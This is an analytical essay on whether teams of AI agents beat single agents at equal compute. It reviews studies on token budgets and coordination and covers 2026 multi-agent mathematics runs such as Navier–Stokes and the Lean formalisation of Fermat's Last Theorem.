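According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4. These factors are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17.2 times. In a statistical model that included the other measures, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

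Kim and colleagues found more direct evidence that an orchestrator catches some mistakes. They counted how often agents failed to use a fact the agents had already established. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised teams.

### Equal limits on thinking

Financial analysis and web search depend on tools as well as reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families without tools, on questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, such as identifying a person from a film and then finding the town where that person was born. A single agent and a whole team had the same limit on thinking tokens.

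The study tested five kinds of team. In the first, the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and each worker passed its result to the next. In the second, agents worked on separate parts of the question in parallel. In the third, each agent had a role, such as extracting facts or raising doubts. In the fourth, the agents debated. In the fifth, they answered independently and a judge chose an answer. The table shows average accuracy over all four models and two sets of questions.

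| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Teams were ahead of the single agent only when the limit was 100 thinking tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning in any arrangement. Some teams also exceeded that limit. On one set of questions, the reported thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 281 for the sequential team and 84 for the single agent.

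At higher limits, the single agent often stopped well before using up its budget. With a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens on the harder questions, DeepSeek's single agent used an average of 724 and was right 41.7% of the time, while its debating team used 2,506 and was right 36.0% of the time. This is strong evidence against that team. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens increased the single agent's average accuracy by less than one point. At 10,000 tokens, debate and the group with a judge had almost caught up with it.

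Gemini 2.5 Pro was a clear exception on the harder questions, where debate beat the plain single agent at every token limit, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list and compare possible interpretations before answering, it reached 45.5%, close enough to debate's score that the difference could be chance. They suspect that the single agent had not been using its whole budget. Google describes Gemini's limit as a guide, and the token counts Gemini reports can be several times larger than the reasoning it shows, so nobody outside Google can match the two sides' compute exactly.

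Tran and Kiela also counted the questions that only one side got right. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, there were 124 for the single agent and 72 for the sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other names as the single agent, which helped when the single agent had not looked far enough. But on 23 of the questions it got wrong, the team had written down the right answer and then left it out of its final response.

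### Does passing messages lose information?

That kind of loss is the basis of a mathematical argument for single agents. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team writes on the basis of *C*. A rule called the data processing inequality says that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. Anyone who has the full text could write the same summary and then proceed exactly as the team does. The best possible decision based on *C* is therefore at least as good as the best possible decision based on *M*.

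The inequality is correct, but it applies to an ideal reader with unlimited computing power, while real models are limited mainly by what they can work out from the text. The question about the gems already contains all the information needed to find the answer, 595. Working out that there are 140 rubies adds no information in this sense, yet a model that writes this down is more likely to reach 595. If the inequality settled which method works best, it would also show that thinking step by step is useless.

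Sajjadi Mohammadabadi similarly argues that when all the agents have the same evidence, discussion cannot add information, but it is still one way of using computation on that evidence. Only an experiment can show whether it works better than voting or thinking for longer.

The argument also assumes that the team's messages come from text that the single agent has in its context. That assumption is reasonable for a short question but wrong for agents that search different websites, because together they may read more than a single context can hold.

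Tran and Kiela recognise that a real agent does not use its context perfectly, and they predict that teams become competitive when it uses the context badly. To test this, they damaged the text given to a Qwen model with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they masked 30% of the tokens, the single agent scored 23.4% and the sequential team scored 22.1%. At 50% the two were level, and at 70% the team scored 23.1% and the single agent 22.0%. The team was also ahead when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, but the single agent stayed ahead when they deleted 70% of the tokens or added irrelevant sentences.

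This supports the prediction only weakly, because the changes were small and did not appear with every kind of damage. A damaged short question also differs from the situation of an agent that has worked for hours, whose context may be legible but too long to use well.

### Separating coordination from extra attempts

Even when a team beats a single answer, the gain may come from having several attempts. The framework in *PACE* splits the team's lead over a single answer into three parts:

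1. The gain from a vote among as many independent answers as the team has agents.
2. The further gain from a larger vote that uses as many tokens as the team.
3. The difference between the team and that larger vote.

Only the last part measures coordination. In the study by Choi and colleagues, for example, debate scored 4.5 points higher on average than a single answer, while a vote on the agents' first answers scored 7.6 points higher. The debate itself therefore lost at least 3.1 points compared with the best use of the same budget.

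Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to 516 team configurations from nine published studies, including those by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. Five of the studies compared teams with both a single answer and a sampled baseline, usually a vote. The team beat the single answer in 123 of those comparisons, but in 53 of the 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. Most of those 53 wins over the single answer were so small that they could have been due to chance.

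Across 474 comparisons with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and failed to come out ahead in 74%. Judged by the rule about unequal budgets, the 516 configurations divide as follows:

- In 356, a baseline that used no more of a known resource did at least as well as the team.
- In 51, the team won with an equal limit or at a lower cost.
- In 109, the evidence was not enough to decide.

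These figures describe only the nine studies, not multi-agent systems in general. Six of the nine set out to question the benefits of teams, and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that a new study could plausibly find an advantage for teams. One of the nine did find one, with debate scoring 1.3 points higher than voting and another team design scoring 2.7 points higher, at roughly comparable compute.

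### Replacing the messages with irrelevant ones

*PACE* also includes a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Five agents debated for three rounds and were right 56.7% of the time, using an average of 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers used 13,982 tokens and was right 58.1% of the time. Given the margin of error, debate could still be up to 3.5 points more accurate than voting with the same compute.

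In another version of the debate, the harness replaced each teammate's message with an answer to a different question. The agents were still right 55.0% of the time, 1.7 percentage points less than with real messages. Much of the apparent learning from teammates may therefore come from answering the question again. With real messages, the agents also agreed on the same wrong answer in 16.4% of cases, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

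The agents in that test all saw the same question. For a second test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi wrote 200 hidden-profile tasks in which five agents had to choose one of four candidates using ten criteria. All five agents knew four of the criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. The other six together favoured the right one, but each agent knew only two of them.

| Arrangement | Right choice | Tokens per task |
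|---|---|---|
| One agent with all ten criteria | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote among 30 answers, each based on one agent's criteria | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from other tasks | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random guess | 25.0% | 0 |

Debate did much better than a vote with almost the same compute, but still did worse than guessing. The agents disclosed all their private criteria in only 6% of tasks. Giving all the information to one agent worked best by far and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. This is possible only when someone can collect the evidence in one place and it fits into one context.

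### Why the two studies differ

Kim and colleagues found large gains for teams on financial analysis, while Tran and Kiela found hardly any on multi-step questions. Part of the reason is that one study gave teams and single agents the same number of steps, while the other gave them the same number of thinking tokens. The tasks also differed in how much agents could learn from one another. Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools and started from the same question, so their messages could contain reasoning but no new evidence. In financial analysis, an agent that has read a company's filings can share new evidence with its teammates.

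Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which communication could help: agents have different evidence, an outside verifier checks their changes, or they run on different models that make different mistakes. Financial analysis meets the first condition. However, the audit does not test this explanation on Kim and colleagues' data, because it includes only their software and command-line tasks. Its average of −4.2 points therefore leaves out the tasks on which Kim and colleagues' teams did best.

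*PACE* also offers a possible reason for a threshold. Suppose that in each round of discussion, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *u* and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *w*. If a share *p* of the agents is right, the share changes in one round by

(1 − *p*)*u* − *pw*

A round raises accuracy only if *p*, the agents' accuracy before the round, is below *u*/(*u* + *w*), where *u* is the chance that a wrong answer is corrected and *w* is the chance that a right answer is lost. With *u* = 0.18 and *w* = 0.22, the threshold is 45%. Agents that are right 30% of the time improve to 36% in one round, while agents that are right 70% of the time fall to 60%, because they have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

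I chose these two probabilities to match the threshold of Kim and colleagues, and nobody has measured them in the teams from that paper. Still, the formula shows why the threshold is unlikely to be 45% everywhere. If a verifier blocked nine out of ten changes from right to wrong, *w* would fall to 0.022 and the threshold would rise to 89%, and a perfect verifier would remove the threshold.

### Longer runs and harder problems

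These studies almost never use exact verifiers of this kind. The closest case is a small additional test in *PACE*, in which agents had different parts of the evidence for 80 programming tasks and a program checked their work. Debate with real messages scored 8.7 points higher than debate with irrelevant ones, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The budgets were also much smaller than those of recent systems. Kim and colleagues' runs averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, and Tran and Kiela's highest limit was 10,000. In Park and colleagues' puzzle games, teams overtook independent agents only after about 400,000 tokens per agent. Most agents have not found anything worth sharing after a few thousand tokens, so these results may not hold for runs that last for days.

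Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grows faster than the size of the team. Their formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with seven for a single agent. With a fixed budget, each agent in a growing team would soon have too little left for its own reasoning. But the formula comes from teams of at most nine agents, and a team of hundreds that uses a task board or a tree of orchestrators exchanges far fewer messages per agent than one in which every agent writes to every other.

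Average success rates also hide results on problems that no single agent can solve. If one problem in a hundred were of this kind, and a team raised the chance of solving it from zero to 50%, the team's average score would rise by only half a percentage point. This comparison is rarely available, but in Park and colleagues' game SB26, a few teams succeeded where a single agent allowed as many moves as a whole team did not.

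Newer models may also work together better than the ones in these studies, most of which date from 2025 or earlier. Claude Mythos 5 did so on Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks.

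## What did the largest runs prove, and what did the number of agents contribute?

Kim and colleagues' teams of agents averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, while OpenAI's agents wrote about 13 million tokens each when they solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Repeating such a run with fewer agents would be expensive, so most of the evidence on what thousands of agents can add comes from developers' accounts of single runs.

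### From Euler to Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as a continuous substance. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time even though its energy stays finite.

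OpenAI had been training a new model since August 28. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents worked in groups of various sizes. They could communicate within their group, run code, and read a stored copy of the internet.

The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and settling any of them wins the prize. A and B are the claims that flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on them, while C and D are the claims that flows can break down under a suitable smooth force. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others.

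One of the side problems asked the same question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI had included it as an "easier" problem and was surprised when the agents solved it. Nearly 100 of them worked together for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid can break down even without an outside force.

OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was its most promising target. It moved agents there from the other Millennium Prize Problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts. The agents switched to a version of the model with more training when it became available.

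OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. A group of about 10,000 agents given these prompts found the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents had started. The older model GPT‑6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Since the Euler result took about 50 hours, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes lasted at most about 38 of the 88 hours.

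### What an average agent did

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. For 10,000 agents, that averages 270 messages and about 13 million tokens each. The true averages may be lower, because the totals probably include the output of smaller groups that worked on the same problem.

On average, an agent sent one message for every 48,000 tokens it wrote. Most of the team's 50 million pairs of agents therefore never exchanged a direct message, unless many messages went to large numbers of agents at once. The agents seem to have spent most of their effort on their own work. They must have stored or summarised much of that work, since an average agent's 13 million tokens would fill a 256,000-token context about 50 times.

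Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The whole effort, including the problems the agents did not solve, used 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens. More than half of the tokens therefore went to problems other than Navier–Stokes.

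### Could fewer agents have found the proof?

To find out what the number of agents contributed, OpenAI would have to run a compute-matched comparison between 100 and 10,000 agents with the same model and the same prompts. OpenAI reports no run of this kind. Several other things changed as the team grew:

- The prompts came to include the Euler solution.
- A better version of the model replaced the first one.
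- Codex pooled findings that separate groups had made.
- Researchers chose which problem to concentrate on and when to pool the findings.

The new model was probably essential. OpenAI launched the effort partly because the model had done much better than its predecessors on internal tests, and it describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra. But OpenAI has not reported giving the problem to 10,000 Astra agents, so we don't know whether they would have failed.

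The success does not show that the agents needed to communicate, either. If each agent had only a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding alone, there would still have been a better than even chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents would succeed. The pooling of findings is better evidence for teamwork, because the successful group built on other groups' results. But that group might have reached the same ideas later without help.

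The Euler result suggests that a much smaller team can make substantial progress. Its 100 agents worked for about 5,000 agent-hours in total, which a team of 10,000 would use in half an hour. According to Scientific American, mathematicians widely saw a breakdown of the Euler equations as a step towards solving Navier–Stokes. It is unclear how many more hours the same 100 agents would have needed to solve Navier–Stokes itself.

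People had also done much of the groundwork. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They build an infinite sequence of flows, called layers, that each stay smooth, then combine them into a single flow that breaks down. By 2023 they had used this method on a version of the Euler equations, but combining the layers made the outside force too irregular for the Millennium Prize Problem. The missing step was to combine the layers while keeping the force smooth. A team that starts from such a method has far less to search than one that has to invent it.

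A dispute over credit makes it even harder to tell what the agents contributed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using several companies' AI models on closely related problems, and by August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Their progress started the rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of this progress and adopted the pair's method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a similar method, while Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means.

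OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the two approaches appear to be different. Whoever is right about the method, the rumour was useful because it suggested that current models could solve such problems. A company needs to know this before it spends millions of dollars on one.

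### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The goal of Anthropic's largest published runs was to *formalise* a known proof rather than discover a new one. They used Andrew Wiles's 1995 

proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. To formalise it, the agents had to write out every step in Lean, including the ones that mathematicians skip, and prove a great deal of published mathematics that nobody had yet put into Lean.

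The first run lasted from August 7 to August 17, 2026, and Anthropic published the result in September. Dozens of agents wrote about 6 billion tokens, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic says several earlier attempts had failed. In those attempts, the agents made some progress at first, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), they also duplicated each other's work.

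The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab research group had built for such projects. Prove2Me stores each theorem as a "card" in a graph much like Danus's fact graph, except that it also holds statements not yet proved. Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and other agents can ask which unproved cards are ready to work on. Each card has a plain-language description, so agents can search for results they might reuse.

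Prove2Me keeps the statement of a theorem in one file and its proof in another. An agent can therefore prove a theorem from three lemmas while other agents are still proving the lemmas, because Lean only needs the lemmas' statements to check the theorem's proof. This raises *f*, the share of the work that can be done in parallel in Amdahl's law. Agents still have to split the theorem into the right statements before they can prove them, and that part is harder to share.

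If one of the statements is false, every proof that depends on it is worthless. Agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false ones early. Agents also corrected each other's plans. On the fourth day, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another checked it and noticed that its proof relied on Ribet's theorem, which was expected to take months.

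Such estimates were often too pessimistic. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three more weeks to prove a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished the proof that evening. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and is 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

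Some of that length is repetition. Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof, and Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Prove2Me let agents work on separate cards with little communication, so they often proved the same thing again.

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia developed Prove2Me, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise. People wrote no mathematics and no Lean code apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents also adapted 106 files from existing Lean projects.

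Because Prove2Me checks each card separately, the team later rebuilt the whole proof as a single Lean project. Two outside checking programs also accepted it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a long-term project to formalise the theorem, confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* also reports that he thinks the result reveals nothing new about mathematics itself.

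### The same theorem in 28.7 hours

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents had formalised the theorem again, in 28.7 hours and with a third of the tokens. Martin (2026) calls this a "toy experiment" in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Almost everything else had changed along with the size of the team, so the improvement may not be due to the larger team.

| | First run | Second run |
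|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000: one lead and 999 helpers |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Harness | Prove2Me | A code repository, a shared database and other general tools |
| Material supplied | The theorem's statement, Mathlib and other Lean projects | 60 statements with their definitions, a one-sentence outline, Mathlib and 47 lemmas from the first run |
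| Direction during the run | Occasional priorities from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

The 60 statements were the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. Agents in the first run had to find their own intermediate statements, and some of these were false. The second team started with milestones that fitted together and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved, though it is unclear how much work these lemmas saved.

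The lead agent split the work and assigned parts to the helpers. Agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The database safely handles simultaneous changes from 1,000 agents, so they avoided the trouble Cursor's agents had with their shared file. Each agent wrote in its own branch of the code repository and submitted finished proofs to a common branch, where a grader checked them.

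The second run was about 9.2 times as fast as the first (28.7 hours compared with 264). This is because the second team wrote about three times as fast (about 70 million tokens per hour compared with about 23 million) and needed only a third as many tokens.

The extra agents can explain why the team wrote faster, but the lower token use more likely came from the better model, the ready-made milestones and the supplied lemmas, because larger teams usually write more in total.

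Writing three times as fast is also a small gain for so many extra agents. If "dozens" means about 50, the second team had 20 times as many members, so each agent wrote less than a sixth as much per hour. Many may have been waiting for Lean to check a proof or for another agent to finish something they needed.

Anthropic also ran teams of 100 on a single shared machine, but had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. These failures show that large teams need suitable hardware, but not how well 100 agents would have done on the mathematics with a machine each, as the 1,000 agents had.

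The clearest change is in the harness. In August, agents with no specialised platform lost track of the project. In November, agents running on a newer model managed with general tools, although they had more help with the plan. A better model may reduce the need for elaborate coordination software, but another run of Fable 5.2 without the milestones and lemmas would test this much better.

### Results from smaller runs

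Some long-standing problems have needed far less computation. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions by an internal version of Astra to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, along with Lean versions of the results. Nobody had made progress on the main result for any of these problems in at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, relays OpenAI's statement that each solution cost less than $2,000 at GPT‑5.6 Sol's token prices.

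At $30 per million output tokens, $2,000 buys at most 67 million tokens, about as many as five average agents wrote in the Navier–Stokes run. Willison also calculates that the 300 billion tokens from OpenAI's whole September effort would cost $15 million at GPT‑6 Astra's prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, or 3,250 times the $2,000 budget.

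As Willison points out, OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried 100 problems to solve ten, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, counting the failed attempts. That would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of Navier–Stokes. The ten proofs show that a large budget is often unnecessary, but not that a single agent is enough, because it is unclear how many agents worked on each problem.

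In August 2026, a small team of agents using an unreleased Claude model also found a new lower bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a function connected with the prime numbers equals zero. Anthropic reports that the work took two sessions and 31 million tokens, less than a four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, first asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, Claude coordinated about 60 sub-agents for a day and a half. They wrote hundreds of small programs, ran 2,400 commands and tested ideas numerically against known zeros of the function.

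The team succeeded where the first session had failed, but it also went much deeper into the problem. One agent that worked for as long and wrote as much might have found the same bound. The run still shows that a team of 60 can produce new mathematics without a mathematician directing it.

Formalisation can also require few resources. In a separate small experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents collaborated through Prove2Me and finished in three days. In the cycle double cover run, 64 sub-agents needed less than an hour.

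The problems in these smaller runs were probably easier than Navier–Stokes, so the runs don't show that OpenAI could have solved it with 60 agents. But they show that some problems that have been open for ten or even 50 years can be solved with far fewer than 10,000 agents. It would therefore make sense to try a small team before using a very large one.

### The results of autumn 2026

The autumn results are harder to use as evidence about teams, because even the approximate number of agents is usually unclear. On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced algorithms for 3-SAT that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 3-SAT problem is to set each of *n* variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan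 Paturi proposed in 1999, is that any algorithm's running time must also grow exponentially with *n*.

The new algorithms beat that growth rate, but only on problems far too large to occur in practice. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every combination only when there are more than 10^10,000 variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's best version also amounts to an exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer's memory. Szeider also found that OpenAI's Lean proof states a weaker bound than the paper does, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

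*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) attributes OpenAI's proof to "an internal AI system", which could mean one agent or thousands. Anthropic dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to October 16. Two companies with different harnesses announced the same result on the same day, so the result probably did not depend on how one company organises its agents. Both companies, however, have strong models and large amounts of compute.

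Both companies also released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, cannot in general be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared in November. It is unclear how many agents contributed in either case.

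Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) is more informative about how the agents were organised. The conjecture predicts statistical patterns in certain objects from number theory. In December, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Two days later, OpenAI released a proof that there are "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal model.

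In the table below, a question mark means that the detail is unclear.

| Result in 2026 | Model | Agents | Time | Output tokens | Human direction | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open problems (August) | Internal version of Astra | ? | ? | Under $2,000 worth each | Choice of problems | Lean |
| Bound related to the Riemann hypothesis (August) | Unreleased Claude | About 60 | Two sessions, the second 1.5 days | 31 million | Two or more general prompts | Numerical tests; otherwise ? |
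| Fermat, first run (August) | Comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | Occasional priorities | Lean and two outside checkers |
| Euler (September) | Internal OpenAI model | Nearly 100 | 50 hours | ? | Choice of problem | ? |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Internal OpenAI model, upgraded midway | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | 130 billion | Choice of problem, new prompts, pooling of findings | Lean |
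| 3-SAT, OpenAI (October) | Internal OpenAI system | ? | ? | ? | ? | Lean, for a weaker bound |
| 3-SAT, Anthropic (October) | Internal Claude | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Fermat, second run (November) | Early Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 2 billion | 60 statements and 47 lemmas supplied | Lean |
| VP ≠ VNP, two proofs (November) | Anthropic and OpenAI models | ? | ? | ? | ? | Lean |
| Case of Cohen–Lenstra (December) | Internal Gemini 4 | A team of unclear size | ? | ? | Guidance from a mathematician | Computer check of the main theorems |
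| Exotic four-dimensional spheres (December) | Internal OpenAI model | ? | ? | ? | ? | Lean, for the main result |

Even complete figures would not show the effect of team size, because companies do not choose the size at random. OpenAI assigned many more agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result made it look like the most promising Millennium Prize Problem. If companies tend to enlarge teams that are already close to success, large teams will succeed more often than their size alone would explain.

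## Can many agents of a weaker model do the work of a stronger one?

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their largest teams on some of their best models, so those runs can't show whether extra agents make up for a weaker model. Anyone choosing between a larger team and a stronger model needs to know how many attempts by the weaker model are worth one by the stronger.

### The exchange rate

Suppose the weaker model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt and the stronger one with probability *q*. One attempt by the stronger model is worth *k* attempts by the weaker one when the weaker model's best@k equals *q*, which gives

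*k* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Weaker model's chance | Stronger model's chance | Weaker attempts worth one stronger attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 105 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | about 10,000 |
| 0 | 0.1 | no number is enough |

The number of attempts a weaker model needs to match a stronger model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt can be three on an easy problem and 10,000 on a hard one, because a small advantage at each step multiplies over a long problem. If the weaker model gets each step right half the time and the stronger one 80% of the time, their chances of solving a ten-step problem in one attempt are about 0.001 and 0.107, and the weaker model needs 116 attempts to match the stronger one. With twenty steps, it needs about 12,000.

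The rate drops sharply if a verifier can confirm each step before the next one begins. The weaker model then needs two attempts per step on average and the stronger one 1.25, so the rate is 1.6 however long the problem is. Agents that can check and share partial results therefore need far fewer attempts to match a better model than agents that each have to solve the whole problem.

Sol costs five times as much per token as Luna, so Luna is cheaper only on problems where it needs fewer than five attempts to match one Sol attempt of the same length. Even then, something has to pick out the right answer from Luna's attempts, and this checking adds to the cost.

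### Small models that caught up

In *PaCoRe*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to use attempts made by copies of itself. At the highest setting, 32 copies attempt the problem, and the harness keeps only the conclusion of each. Four new copies read all 32 conclusions and attempt the problem themselves. One last copy reads those four answers and gives the final answer.

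| Test | One run, before this training | The team | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 75.4% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| IMO AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 64.6% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 70.6% | 78.2% | 83.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 9.3% | 16.0% | 26.0% |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 33.3% | 48.0% | 71.1% |

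The team beat GPT-5 in mathematics but remained well behind on the other three tests. Adding more copies of a small model doesn't supply facts the model never learned. This likely explains the difference, since competition problems mostly require reasoning, while Humanity's Last Exam also requires specialist knowledge.

The team also used about 1.8 million tokens per HMMT problem, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5, so it would save money only if its tokens cost less than about a hundredth as much. A vote among 256 independent attempts used nearly seven times as many tokens as the team and scored only 84.7%, so letting agents read earlier conclusions seems to have been much more useful than taking a vote. However, the attempts in the vote came from a model without the extra training.

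A second example comes from broad web searches, which are easier to divide. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to act both as a lead agent and as up to ten sub-agents working in parallel. The team was tested on 200 tasks that required compiling a table of facts, and scored by F1, which penalises both missing and wrong entries. It scored 40.0% on individual entries, almost as much as the 41.3% scored by a single agent running on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The gap was larger on complete rows, where the team scored 15.3% and the single agent 20.7%. A team running on DeepSeek-R1 might have scored higher still.

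Both small models had been trained for teamwork. Small models without such training tend to gain little from reworking their own answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared seven ways of using extra tokens on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and none beat a vote among repeated attempts that used the same number of tokens. Every method that asked the model to assess or rewrite its own output did worse than the vote. A weaker model needs more help from other agents, but it may also be less able to judge what they have written.

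### An orchestrator that never solves the problem

Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, let an orchestrator decide how to spend the extra computation. The orchestrator does not work on the problem itself. It chooses among three actions, each carried out by a fresh copy of the same model:

- **Discover:** a worker attempts the problem using an approach that the orchestrator names.
- **Compare:** a worker reads several earlier solutions and writes a new one.
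- **Accept:** the orchestrator proposes a solution as final, and a worker tries to refute it.

The run ends if the last worker cannot refute the solution. Otherwise, that worker's answer joins the collection and the search continues. The orchestrator starts with a budget of 20 calls to workers, which the harness renews after each refutation. The fifth proposal is final and is not checked.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam: one call | With ODSA | LiveCodeBench: one call | With ODSA |
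|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.7% | 60.7% | 81.3% | 95.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | 50.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0% | 75.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% |

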